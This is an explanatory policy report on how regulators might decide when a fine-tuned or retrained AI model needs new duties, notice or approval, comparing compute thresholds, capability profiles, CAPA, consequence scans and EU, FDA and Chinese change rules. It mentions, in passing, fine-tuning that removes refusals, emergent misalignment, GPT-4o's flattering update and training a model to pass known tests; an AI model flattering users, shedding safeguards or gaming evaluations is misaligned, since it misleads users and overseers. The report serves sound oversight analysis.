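Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. One of their two methods compares capability profiles. A tester gives the model questions graded by difficulty and works out, for each of four broad cognitive domains, how difficult the questions can get before the model starts to fail. The four resulting scores form the profile. A companion study proposes the same tests for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so testers could use the results for both purposes.

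Suppose the original model scores (3.0, 2.5, 4.0, 3.5) and the modified one scores (3.2, 2.5, 4.6, 3.4). The tester can add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9

Or the tester can take only the largest difference, which is 0.6. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the modified model counts as new, or at least meets one of the conditions for being new.

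Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes changes in every domain and because successive changes add up. Suppose one company raises a model's score in one domain by 0.5, and another company then raises its score in a second domain by 0.5. Measured from the original model, the sum rises from 0.5 to 1.0 after the second change, while the largest difference stays at 0.5. With the sum, a regulator could keep a running total of modifications that each look minor, provided that later ones don't reverse earlier ones. The largest difference is more useful for spotting a big jump in a single domain.

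Both versions treat a loss of ability like a gain. A modifier who compresses a model to run on a phone, making it worse at everything, could end up with a "new" model. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so a threshold that ignores whether a model gained or lost ability might catch many modifications that pose little danger.

Capability profiles also miss narrow improvements. If a model gets much better at one kind of laboratory procedure, its four broad scores may barely move. The profiles don't measure what a model is inclined to do with its abilities, either. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, since a change in these can alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same, but they leave the details to future work.

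### Comparing individual answers

The other method compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so CAPA measures how much they agree beyond that.

The tester gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and records the probability each model assigns to every option. For each question, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement.

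The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose the original assigns an average probability of 0.8 to the correct option and the modified model 0.7, with four options per question. Unrelated models would agree on the correct option with probability 0.8 × 0.7. They would both be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.3, and would then pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time:

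expected agreement = 0.8 × 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58

If the observed agreement is 0.79, then

CAPA = (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a score of 1 means that both assign 100% probability to the same answer every time. The lower the score, the stronger the case for treating the modified model as a different one.

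CAPA can reveal changes that a capability profile doesn't show. If a modification makes a model fail some questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answer equally difficult ones it used to fail, the profile stays the same but CAPA falls. Conversely, if a model answers all the easier questions as before but improves sharply at the next level of difficulty, its profile changes a lot and CAPA may change little.

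The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. A regulator worried about biology could use a biology test, but would learn nothing about cybersecurity. Testing everything would be impractical. CAPA also works best with multiple-choice questions, which are unlike most of what people ask language models to do.

The formula creates another difficulty for a legal threshold, because a model compared with itself need not score 1. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every question and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Its observed agreement with an identical copy is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)² ≈ 0.653, which equals its expected agreement, so CAPA is 0. Real models' confidence varies between questions, so they would score above 0, but a regulator would still have to compare the original with itself first and then measure any fall from that score. A simpler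 version of CAPA, which uses only the option each model chooses, avoids this problem, but Goel and colleagues found it less useful for predicting changes in behaviour.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to their other method, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. Profiles are a reasonable way to decide whether a model is new under the Act, but they are less convincing for deciding whether it needs a safety check, because a dangerous improvement may be confined to one subject.

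They don't propose a threshold for either method, but suggest that policymakers look at how many modified models each possible threshold would catch. The threshold would also have to be higher than the random variation in a model's answers from one run to the next.

Because extensive testing is a burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using compute, cost or the amount of data to predict how much a model's behaviour will change. They warn that this needs evidence, since different training methods get different results from the same compute. They propose applying a common method at several strengths to a range of models and measuring how far each model's profile moves. If compute predicted these changes well, regulators could base a compute threshold on the results. Most modifiers use a few popular techniques, such as LoRA, distillation and quantisation, so regulators could start with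 those.

Pacchiardi and colleagues are more pessimistic about setting limits in advance. Ideally, a developer could show before release that a given amount of fine-tuning would not change a model's behaviour beyond a certain limit. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

### Adding a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg combine compute with an assessment of what could go wrong. They first consider treating all fine-tuning as substantial until tests show that the model's risks are materially unchanged. This fits the evidence that small changes can be dangerous, but many small companies couldn't do the testing. They also consider the opposite approach, which they attribute to the Commission, of presuming that a modification below the compute threshold is minor. This is simple but lets dangerous small changes through.

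Hacker and Holweg propose a "compute and consequence scanning" test, which keeps the one-third threshold and adds a second way to become a provider. A modifier below the threshold has to consider who the change could harm and how, and becomes a provider if this scan finds a major new or increased risk. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by how severe, likely and hard to detect each failure is. Hacker and Holweg accept that a third of the original compute is a high threshold, but consider it justified if regulators always combine it with a scan. The Commission's guidelines don't require a scan.

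The scan also covers changes that use no training compute. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally be a minor modification, but connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files could be a substantial one. Standing instructions to produce hate speech could also count as a substantial modification. For fine-tuning, the source of the data matters more than its quantity. Even a small set of extremist posts can be harmful, while well-chosen industrial data is usually harmless.

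A modifier must follow the rules for systemic risk only if the change affects systemic risk. If the change poses any other significant risk under the Act, the modifier takes on the ordinary duties of a model provider. Hacker and Holweg apply this to a company that fine-tunes a model on news reports, after which the model falsely accuses a real person of a crime. They think a scan would have revealed the danger, so the company becomes a provider even if it used very little compute.

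This example suggests that the test could apply to many people. Many companies train on documents that mention real people, and a cautious lawyer could find a significant risk in most of these cases. Hacker and Holweg also treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial unless the modifier has evidence that the risks are unchanged.

The scan also requires legal judgement. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an obsolete manual. Workers could be killed, but they would not classify the company as a model provider, because ordinary liability law already gives it a reason to keep its manuals up to date. They would make an exception only for truly catastrophic consequences. A start-up would therefore have to judge both how serious a risk is and whether another law deals with it adequately.

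The test tracks risk much better than compute alone. But it is easier to game, because the modifier runs the scan and has an interest in finding nothing. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing a short list of changes that always count, such as training on data about biological weapons.

### A filter in three questions

Williams and colleagues propose a narrower approach. It asks up to three questions:

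1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier significantly altered the safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. If not, does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier also has duties.

For the third question, regulators could publish warning signs. Williams and colleagues suggest three: the original developer has warned against this kind of modification, the modified model is much better at tasks in a high-risk field, or the modification used a lot of compute. For compute, they mention an initial figure of 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the figure would be 10^24 FLOP, about a thirteenth of what the one-third rule allows for the 405-billion-parameter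 Llama model. They add that somebody still needs to check whether high compute indicates greater risk.

A modifier covered by the filter would have to register with a regulator and describe the original model, the changes and the intended use. It would also have to show that the changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it has dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. Regulators could exempt modifications of a model if its original developer had shown that the model was not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards.

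The filter is fairly easy to apply to someone who advertises a model as no longer refusing requests. The first question also excludes most modifiers, since most original models are too small to be regulated. However, the filter misses a weak model that somebody has made much more capable, as Williams and colleagues recognise.

The word "knowingly" causes more trouble. A company that tests its fine-tuned model and finds weaker safeguards takes on duties it could have avoided by not testing, since it could then honestly claim that it didn't know. Unless the law also requires some testing, the filter gives modifiers a reason not to test their models.

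Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers, rather than introducing the filter immediately. They would extend duties to modifiers if modified models still caused enough harm. Harm is hard to trace to a modification, so the evidence for extending those duties might arrive late or never.

### One cheap modification, tested each way

Suppose a company takes the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tunes it on 3 million tokens so that it refuses fewer requests. The new model answers many dangerous questions that the original declined, but it knows no more than before. The fine-tuning takes

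6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6) ≈ 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | Not covered | The compute is 1.7 million times below the threshold |
| Capability-profile distance | Same model | The four scores are almost unchanged |
| CAPA | Probably the same model | The models choose similar answers, and the method leaves out refusals |
| Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test | Covered | A scan should reveal a major increase in risk |
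| GovAI's filter | Covered | The law regulates the original, and the company altered its safeguards on purpose |

The CAPA result doesn't reflect how differently the two models respond to dangerous questions, because Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend considering only the probabilities of the answer options and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose the original model would refuse a question 90% of the time and gives the four options probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The modified model never refuses and gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. After rescaling, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the comparison leaves out the most important change, which is that the modified model no longer refuses.

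The hybrid test and GovAI's filter give the right answer here because they take account of safeguards directly. Now suppose the company accidentally weakened the model's refusals while training it to tutor schoolchildren. The one-third rule and both of Pacchiardi and colleagues' methods give the same results as before. A consequence scan limited to the data and the planned use would probably find nothing wrong, although Hacker and Holweg warn that even minor fine-tuning can have unexpected effects. GovAI's filter would not apply either, because the company neither meant to change the safeguards nor knew that it had, and may have no other reason for concern.

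The company would discover the accident if it gave both models the same harmful requests and compared the answers. Hacker and Holweg recommend this before-and-after testing as good practice. It is hard to decide who must do it, because a duty to test can't depend on what the test would find. The duty would have to apply to everyone who fine-tunes a sufficiently capable model, including people who have changed very little.

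## When must a retrained model be reported or assessed again?

Deciding who must test a model is just as hard when its own developer retrains it. Under EU law, a general-purpose model remains the same model however much its provider retrains it, so only the rules on updates can require a new check. A government can ask the developer to report a change afterwards, to report it beforehand, or to wait for a new assessment. Medicine and aircraft regulators have long used such rules, and lawmakers have borrowed some of their methods for AI.

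### Changes to medicines and aircraft

A company that sells a medicine in the EU must tell the regulator about almost any change to the terms of the medicine's authorisation. The procedure depends on how much the change could affect quality, safety or effectiveness.

| Type of change | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Type IA: minor, with little or no effect | A supplier changes its name | Make the change, then report it, usually within a year |
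| Type IB: other minor changes | A longer shelf life | Report the change, then make it if the regulator doesn't object within 30 days |
| Type II: major | Use against a new disease | Wait for approval, usually after a 60-day assessment |

The European Commission publishes a list that sorts changes into these types. A change missing from the list normally counts as Type IB, though the regulator can treat it as major. For some planned manufacturing changes, a company can also agree in advance on a protocol for testing the result. The regulator reviews the protocol as a major change, and the planned change later goes through a lighter procedure. This is similar to a pre-agreed change plan, which lets a company make the future changes it describes without a new approval once the regulator has assessed the plan.

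In aviation, the regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. If another company makes a major alteration, such as fitting a satellite internet antenna to an airliner's roof, it needs a supplemental type certificate. The manufacturer, which normally holds the type certificate, can instead ask the regulator to approve the change under that certificate. Either company has to show that the antenna is sound and that the aircraft is still safe with it attached, because extra drag and new holes in the fuselage affect parts that the company didn't alter. If an alteration is so extensive that the regulator would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the company must apply for a new type certificate.

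In the EU, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a general-purpose model has to document only its modification. The aviation approach fits language models better, because training a model on one task can change its answers on unrelated subjects. In the experiments on insecure code, a model trained on programming tasks gave worse answers to questions about marriage.

### The EU rule for high-risk systems

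The AI Act has a change rule of this kind for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

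- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. But CERRE points out that under the EU's Blue Guide, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

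Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Developers instead retrain most language models from time to time and then release the result. Providers of these models can rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes planned changes to any high-risk system.

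A provider can therefore reduce its later work by planning for many changes at the start, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. This is worrying because providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. A provider of recruitment software could write a broad plan, approve it, and later decide that an update falls within it, without any outside review.

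### Which updates are substantial?

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to choose employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that evaluates candidates from video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the initial assessment.

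Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, or use a setting provided by the vendor to lower the minimum score for the shortlist. Lowering the minimum score doesn't change the code or the training data, but it can change who gets an interview.

The retailer might also periodically retrain the software on the latest twelve months of applications. CERRE notes that this can shift performance between demographic groups. Suppose the software missed 10% of well-qualified men and 11% of well-qualified women before retraining, and misses 7% and 14% afterwards. If the retailer receives equal numbers of applications from each, the average error is still 10.5%, but the gap has grown from one percentage point to seven. A plan that simply permits "retraining on recent applications" doesn't limit this gap. If the plan set a maximum gap of, say, two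 points, it would be clear that the update needs a new assessment.

In another variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, and the software's accuracy changes significantly. Legally, the developer that retrained the model still has the same model. But the vendor may have substantially modified its high-risk system by adopting the new version, and so may every other vendor that uses the model in a high-risk product. The developer may know little about these products, and the vendors may know little about the retraining.

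A change to one system can also affect others. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to alert nurses after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, within a pre-agreed plan, and its scores become more accurate. But the third system's alert thresholds were tested against the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though its own provider has changed nothing. The AI Act's definition applies to one system at a time, so every system in this chain could be classified correctly and the danger still missed.

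CERRE wants the Commission's AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modification, much as the EU already does for software in medical devices. It also warns against defining the term so widely that companies stop improving their products. Several of its corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the project or commented on it, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. But the concern is reasonable, because a provider that needs a new assessment for every update will also be slower to fix faults.

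CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial change. This is sensible, because a provider could otherwise change a system completely over two years without ever making a single change large enough to count as substantial.

### An incentive to leave old systems alone

None of these duties applies yet. The postponed high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for planned changes.

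Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A system counts as on the market once the provider has sold or supplied the first unit, so a vendor that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can go on selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. If it significantly changes the design in January 2028, it must comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

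This exemption spares companies from having to rebuild products they designed before the rules applied. It also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make an old system safer. Vendors that build on another company's language model will find it harder to keep a design unchanged, because developers such as OpenAI eventually retire their models. A vendor that has to switch models may lose the exemption if the switch counts as a significant change.

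### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system of pre-agreed change plans for AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged afterwards. This approach suits physical devices such as hip implants better than software that improves with more data. The FDA proposed these plans, which it calls predetermined change control plans, in 2019, and Congress gave it explicit power to approve them in December 2022.

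A manufacturer submits its plan with the device. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and gives the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing will control those risks. The FDA's current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

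The FDA reviews the plan before authorising it. It recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It is willing to consider updates that the software installs automatically. The protocol should also cover how users will learn about an update, how the manufacturer will watch for problems afterwards, and whether the manufacturer can return devices to the previous version. Changing the plan will generally require a new submission.

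### A retraining example

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows this if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version.

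The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original catches 90% of emergencies and that the plan allows a loss of no more than 2 percentage points. The manufacturer retrains the model, and false alarms drop by a third. In a test on 2,000 emergencies, the original catches 1,800 and the new version catches 1,790, or 89.5%. The measured loss is only half a point, but the true loss could be larger because of chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and n is the number of emergencies, a simple 95% margin of error for the difference is

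1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 1.96 × √[(0.9 × 0.1)/2,000 + (0.895 × 0.105)/2,000] ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The true loss could therefore be as much as 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4 points, which is more than the plan allows. With 4,000 emergencies and the same detection rates, the margin of error is 1.3 points and the loss is at most about 1.8, so the new version passes. (This formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the versions case by case would normally give a narrower margin.)

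If a retrained version passes, the manufacturer updates the instructions, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Each update in this example is compared with the original device rather than the latest version, which matters when there are many updates. Suppose each of five updates caught one percentage point fewer emergencies than the version before it. Every update would pass a two-point limit if compared only with its predecessor, and the software would end up catching 85% of emergencies instead of 90%. If compared with the original, the third update would fail. An EU provider could write the same comparison into its own plan, which would achieve much of what CERRE wants from a periodic check.

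In another version of the example, the retrained software can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but the plan covered only detecting instability that has already started and included no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer therefore needs to make a new submission, even though the retraining followed the plan.

A manufacturer can also depart from its plan by testing a permitted change differently from how the plan specifies. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes the change it had planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must submit the change for review. Releasing a device after departing from the plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale.

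Few manufacturers have used these plans. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports on a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. The FDA published its first final guidance on the plans only in December 2024, and some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their software. Dabek and colleagues consider the low figure a missed opportunity and could not explain it. Based on public information, 72% of the plans included a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

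### A plan for a device with a language model

At least one device based on a language model has an authorised change plan. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, together with its change plan, on 23 December 2025. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their doctor. Patients report their blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and it replies with instructions. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc's maker describes it as the first cleared software device in which patients deal directly with large language models.

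The changes listed in the plan do not include the difficult case, retraining or replacing the language model. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says there are six categories of permitted change but lists five: adjustments to default values and clinical definitions, references to new insulin products, extra dosing features, changes to the interface, and new ways of entering data. Any change must also keep the insulin calculation deterministic, meaning that the same readings and the same doctor's rules always produce the same dose.

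This is a good way to build such a device, because the language model handles the conversation and ordinary software does the arithmetic. But if a new version of the model recorded "one fifteen" as "one fifty" more often, the patient could get the wrong dose even though the calculation was correct. The plan doesn't cover a new language model, so the usual rule in the FDA's clearance letter applies. UpDoc would have to make a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and would otherwise review and document it internally. UpDoc shows that a product containing a language model can have a change plan, but it is not a precedent for a plan that covers retraining the model itself.

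### Notice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models rely mainly on reports. The table covers four of them, one of which is voluntary.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets the condition for presumed systemic risk | Two weeks after it does, or after the provider learns that it will | European Commission |
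| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A change materially undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable | Before release, if the provider makes the change on purpose | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public |
| China, rules on recommendation algorithms | Information in an algorithm's official filing changes | Ten working days after the change | Cyberspace administration |

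The EU's two-week notice is of little use for tracking updates, because a provider gives it when a model enters the stricter class and doesn't have to give another for later retraining, however extensive. A developer does have to give notice if its own retraining takes a model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply with the Act, goes further. Providers that sign its safety chapter write a report on each systemic-risk model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think this explanation no longer holds. Those grounds could include more training, new tools, a new kind of use or a serious incident. If a provider changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It also updates the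 reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

This trigger is better than a compute threshold because it depends on whether the old safety case is still valid. But it shares a weakness with GovAI's word "knowingly", because the provider decides whether there are reasonable grounds for concern and may find none if it doesn't look. The six-month update partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to look again even when nobody has noticed a problem.

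SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers large enough to need a published safety framework must explain in it how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each of these companies therefore sets its own threshold, but outsiders can compare the published thresholds and object to a lax one, and California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

In China, the filing duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots. The filing contains the service's name, its field of use, the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of its safety. A company could retrain its model without changing most of these entries, so the duty is better suited to keeping the register accurate than to monitoring retraining. Separate Chinese rules on synthetic content require a security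 assessment for new functions that could influence the public in the same way.

Colorado's 2024 AI law used a definition similar to the EU's. A modification was "intentional and substantial" if it was deliberate and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Changes that a system learned by itself after release were exempt if the company had predicted them in its first impact assessment and documented them. An organisation using the system had 90 days after a substantial modification to reassess it, so people could have been subject to the changed system for three months before the assessment. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, so the definition is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to Colorado law today.

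CERRE finds that the AI Act does not seem to require someone who modifies a system to tell its original provider. It is also unclear what providers and deployers must tell each other about later changes, though the hospital in CERRE's example would need this information.

### Can a developer plan for effects it can't predict?

A pre-agreed plan works well for the intensive care software because the software does one job, and two numbers capture most of what matters about it. A general-purpose language model can't be summarized by so few measures, because people use it for homework, medical questions and code, often through products that the developer has never seen. CERRE adds that a general-purpose system has usually had no initial conformity assessment to compare a new version with. According to the Joint Research Centre study, developers are also unlikely to be able to show in advance,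 at least soon, how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In its account of what went wrong, the company wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

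A change plan would probably not have prevented this, because its tests can catch only the failures that its writers thought of. OpenAI would have written its existing tests into the plan, and the update would have passed them. Tests for refusals would also miss emergent misalignment.

But the episode also suggests what a useful plan for a language model could contain. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and still had the old version. A plan could require a developer to release each update to a small share of users first, watch for defined warning signs, keep the previous version ready, and go back to it if expert testers or users report a serious change in behaviour. The developer could do this without predicting the effects of the retraining, but only if it runs the model itself, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

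Trying an update on a few users first may legally count as releasing it. The AI Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that developers routinely send some users' requests to a new version and compare the results. There is a supervised route for testing high-risk systems with real people, but no equivalent for general-purpose models. If a small trial counts as a release, a developer may have to finish its paperwork before it can collect some of its best evidence about safety.

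Products that use a language model for one purpose are more promising. A vendor of recruitment software can keep a fixed set of past applications, run them through every new version and limit how much the error rate for each group may change. It doesn't need to know how the developer retrained the model. These tests won't reveal every failure, but the failures that matter most in recruitment are easier to list than those of a general chatbot.

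One argument against requiring any assessment before an update is that a developer who learns of a way around a model's safeguards should fix it that day, not wait for a regulator. Medicines law lets a company introduce an urgent safety restriction if the regulator does not object within 24 hours, and apply for the formal change afterwards. A similar rule for AI would need a narrow definition of "urgent", since a developer could describe almost any update as a safety improvement.

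### What a regulator could do with the notices

Collecting a notice of every modification to every model would be unworkable. Hugging Face alone adds about 2,500 new models a day, which could mean over 900,000 notices a year. The number is manageable if only the developers of systemic-risk models have to report. If there were thirty such models, each updated once a month, there would be 360 notices a year, or ten for each of the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit.

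The unit could read all of these but not investigate them all. If each investigation took one person three weeks, 360 would take 1,080 weeks, or about 23 full-time staff. Investigating one update in ten would take two or three people. The regulator could choose half of those updates at random, so that no developer could be sure of avoiding investigation, and the rest because something in the notice looked worrying.

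A useful notice to the regulator would describe what the developer changed and why, and give results for the old version, the new version and the first version the developer assessed, all on the same tests. The regulator could then see whether small changes were adding up to a large one. It could also keep some test questions secret and run them itself, because a developer that knows all the questions can train its model to pass.

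Notices would be useful later even if nobody investigated them at the time. With a dated record of updates, a regulator could check whether complaints about a product began after a particular retraining, and whether other products built on the same model had the same problem. The regulator could also pass notices on to hospitals, banks and software vendors, which could then repeat their own tests.

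Regulators could reasonably sort model updates the way the EU sorts changes to medicines. Developers could report small corrections together once or twice a year. They would report ordinary retraining a few weeks in advance and go ahead unless the regulator objected. They would wait for a decision only if an update gave the model a new dangerous ability or removed an important safeguard. Any update that fitted none of these categories would go into the middle group, as an unlisted change to a medicine does. Developers of open-weight models would have to report even routine updates before uploading them, while the regulator could still act.

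## Should a model need government approval before deployment?

An approval rule burdens developers much more than a notice rule, because they have to wait for the regulator's decision before they can release a model. If the regulator has too few staff, an approval rule delays nearly every model, while a notice rule lets nearly all of them through. Governments can also let developers release what they like, and fine them or restrict the model if something goes wrong. The government then has to show that the company broke a rule, whereas under an approval rule the developer has to show that its model is safe enough.

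Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell discuss whether approval would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define "approval regulation" as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the applicant must carry out. A rule that only requires companies to ask for permission doesn't qualify, because the applicant can't know what it has to prove.

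### The case for deciding in advance

The best reason for requiring approval is that some harms can't be undone. A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. Fines may also fail to deter a small company from a reckless release, because it can't pay more than it owns, however much damage the release does.

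A simple calculation shows how much the possibility of withdrawal matters. Let p be the probability that a release is dangerous and that the regulator's tests would reveal it. Let H be the harm that a refusal would prevent and that nobody could prevent later. Then

expected benefit of requiring approval = p × H

Suppose p is 1 in 200 and the wait costs the developer and its customers $5 million. If the developer runs the model itself and would shut it down after $100 million of harm, the expected benefit of approval is $500,000, which doesn't justify the wait. If the model is open-weight and the harm would reach $10 billion, the expected benefit is $50 million, which does. These figures are invented, and real estimates of p would be little better than guesses, but both conclusions would hold even if p were several times higher or lower.

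The same formula gives a weaker case for requiring approval of modified versions, because they usually add little risk. If blocking one more copy prevents only 1% of the $10 billion in harm, the expected benefit falls back to $500,000. The exception is a modification that gives a model a dangerous ability that no public model has.

Some developers want the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. *License to model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a June 2026 open letter in which Anthropic's chief executive called for regulation to block unsafe public releases of the most powerful models.

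### The case against

Carpenter and Ezell find several reasons why approval suits frontier AI poorly. The regulator has to be able to define the product and know enough about the possible harms to test for them. Approval also works less well if risks can spread from one product or user to others, or if many parties share the work of making and running the product. There are few of these problems with a medicine, because every box contains the same chemical, the main danger is to the patient who takes it, and one company is responsible for it. A fine-tuned language model has nearly all of these problems. Carpenter and Ezell still think that better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

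The most serious objection to requiring approval is that there is no agreed test to base it on, and an approval is only as reliable as the test behind it. Even a good test would block many harmless models if dangerous ones were rare. If 10 of 1,000 modified models were dangerous, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly failed 5% of the rest would block 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of the refusals would be mistakes. No existing test for emergent misalignment or weakened safeguards is known to be that accurate.

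The number of models is also a problem. Even if only 1% of the new models on Hugging Face needed approval, a regulator would receive about 9,000 applications a year.

Approval also tends to favour large firms, which can afford lawyers, testers and a few months without sales. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately, and that rules on original developers may lead those developers to restrict too tightly what others can change. A large developer may sincerely believe in licensing and still benefit when licensing keeps competitors out. A regulator that relies on a few companies for expertise and access may come to see risks as those companies do. A government that can withhold approval can also use that power for purposes other than safety.

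### How China decides which services may launch

China has the main working system of this kind. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover public services such as chatbots. The process is officially called "filing" (备案), but it works much like approval in practice because a company must complete it before launch and officials can turn it down. According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Chinese lawyers (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a generative AI product needs both the ordinary algorithm filing and a separate generative AI filing with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

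For the generative AI filing, the company submits a safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, specified the test. The company needed at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. It tested the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5% of a further 300 that it ought to answer, some of them about China's political system and history. A national standard with a similar test replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

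The company can run this test itself or hire someone to do it, but officials also question the model. The *Financial Times* article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (July 2024) reported that officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

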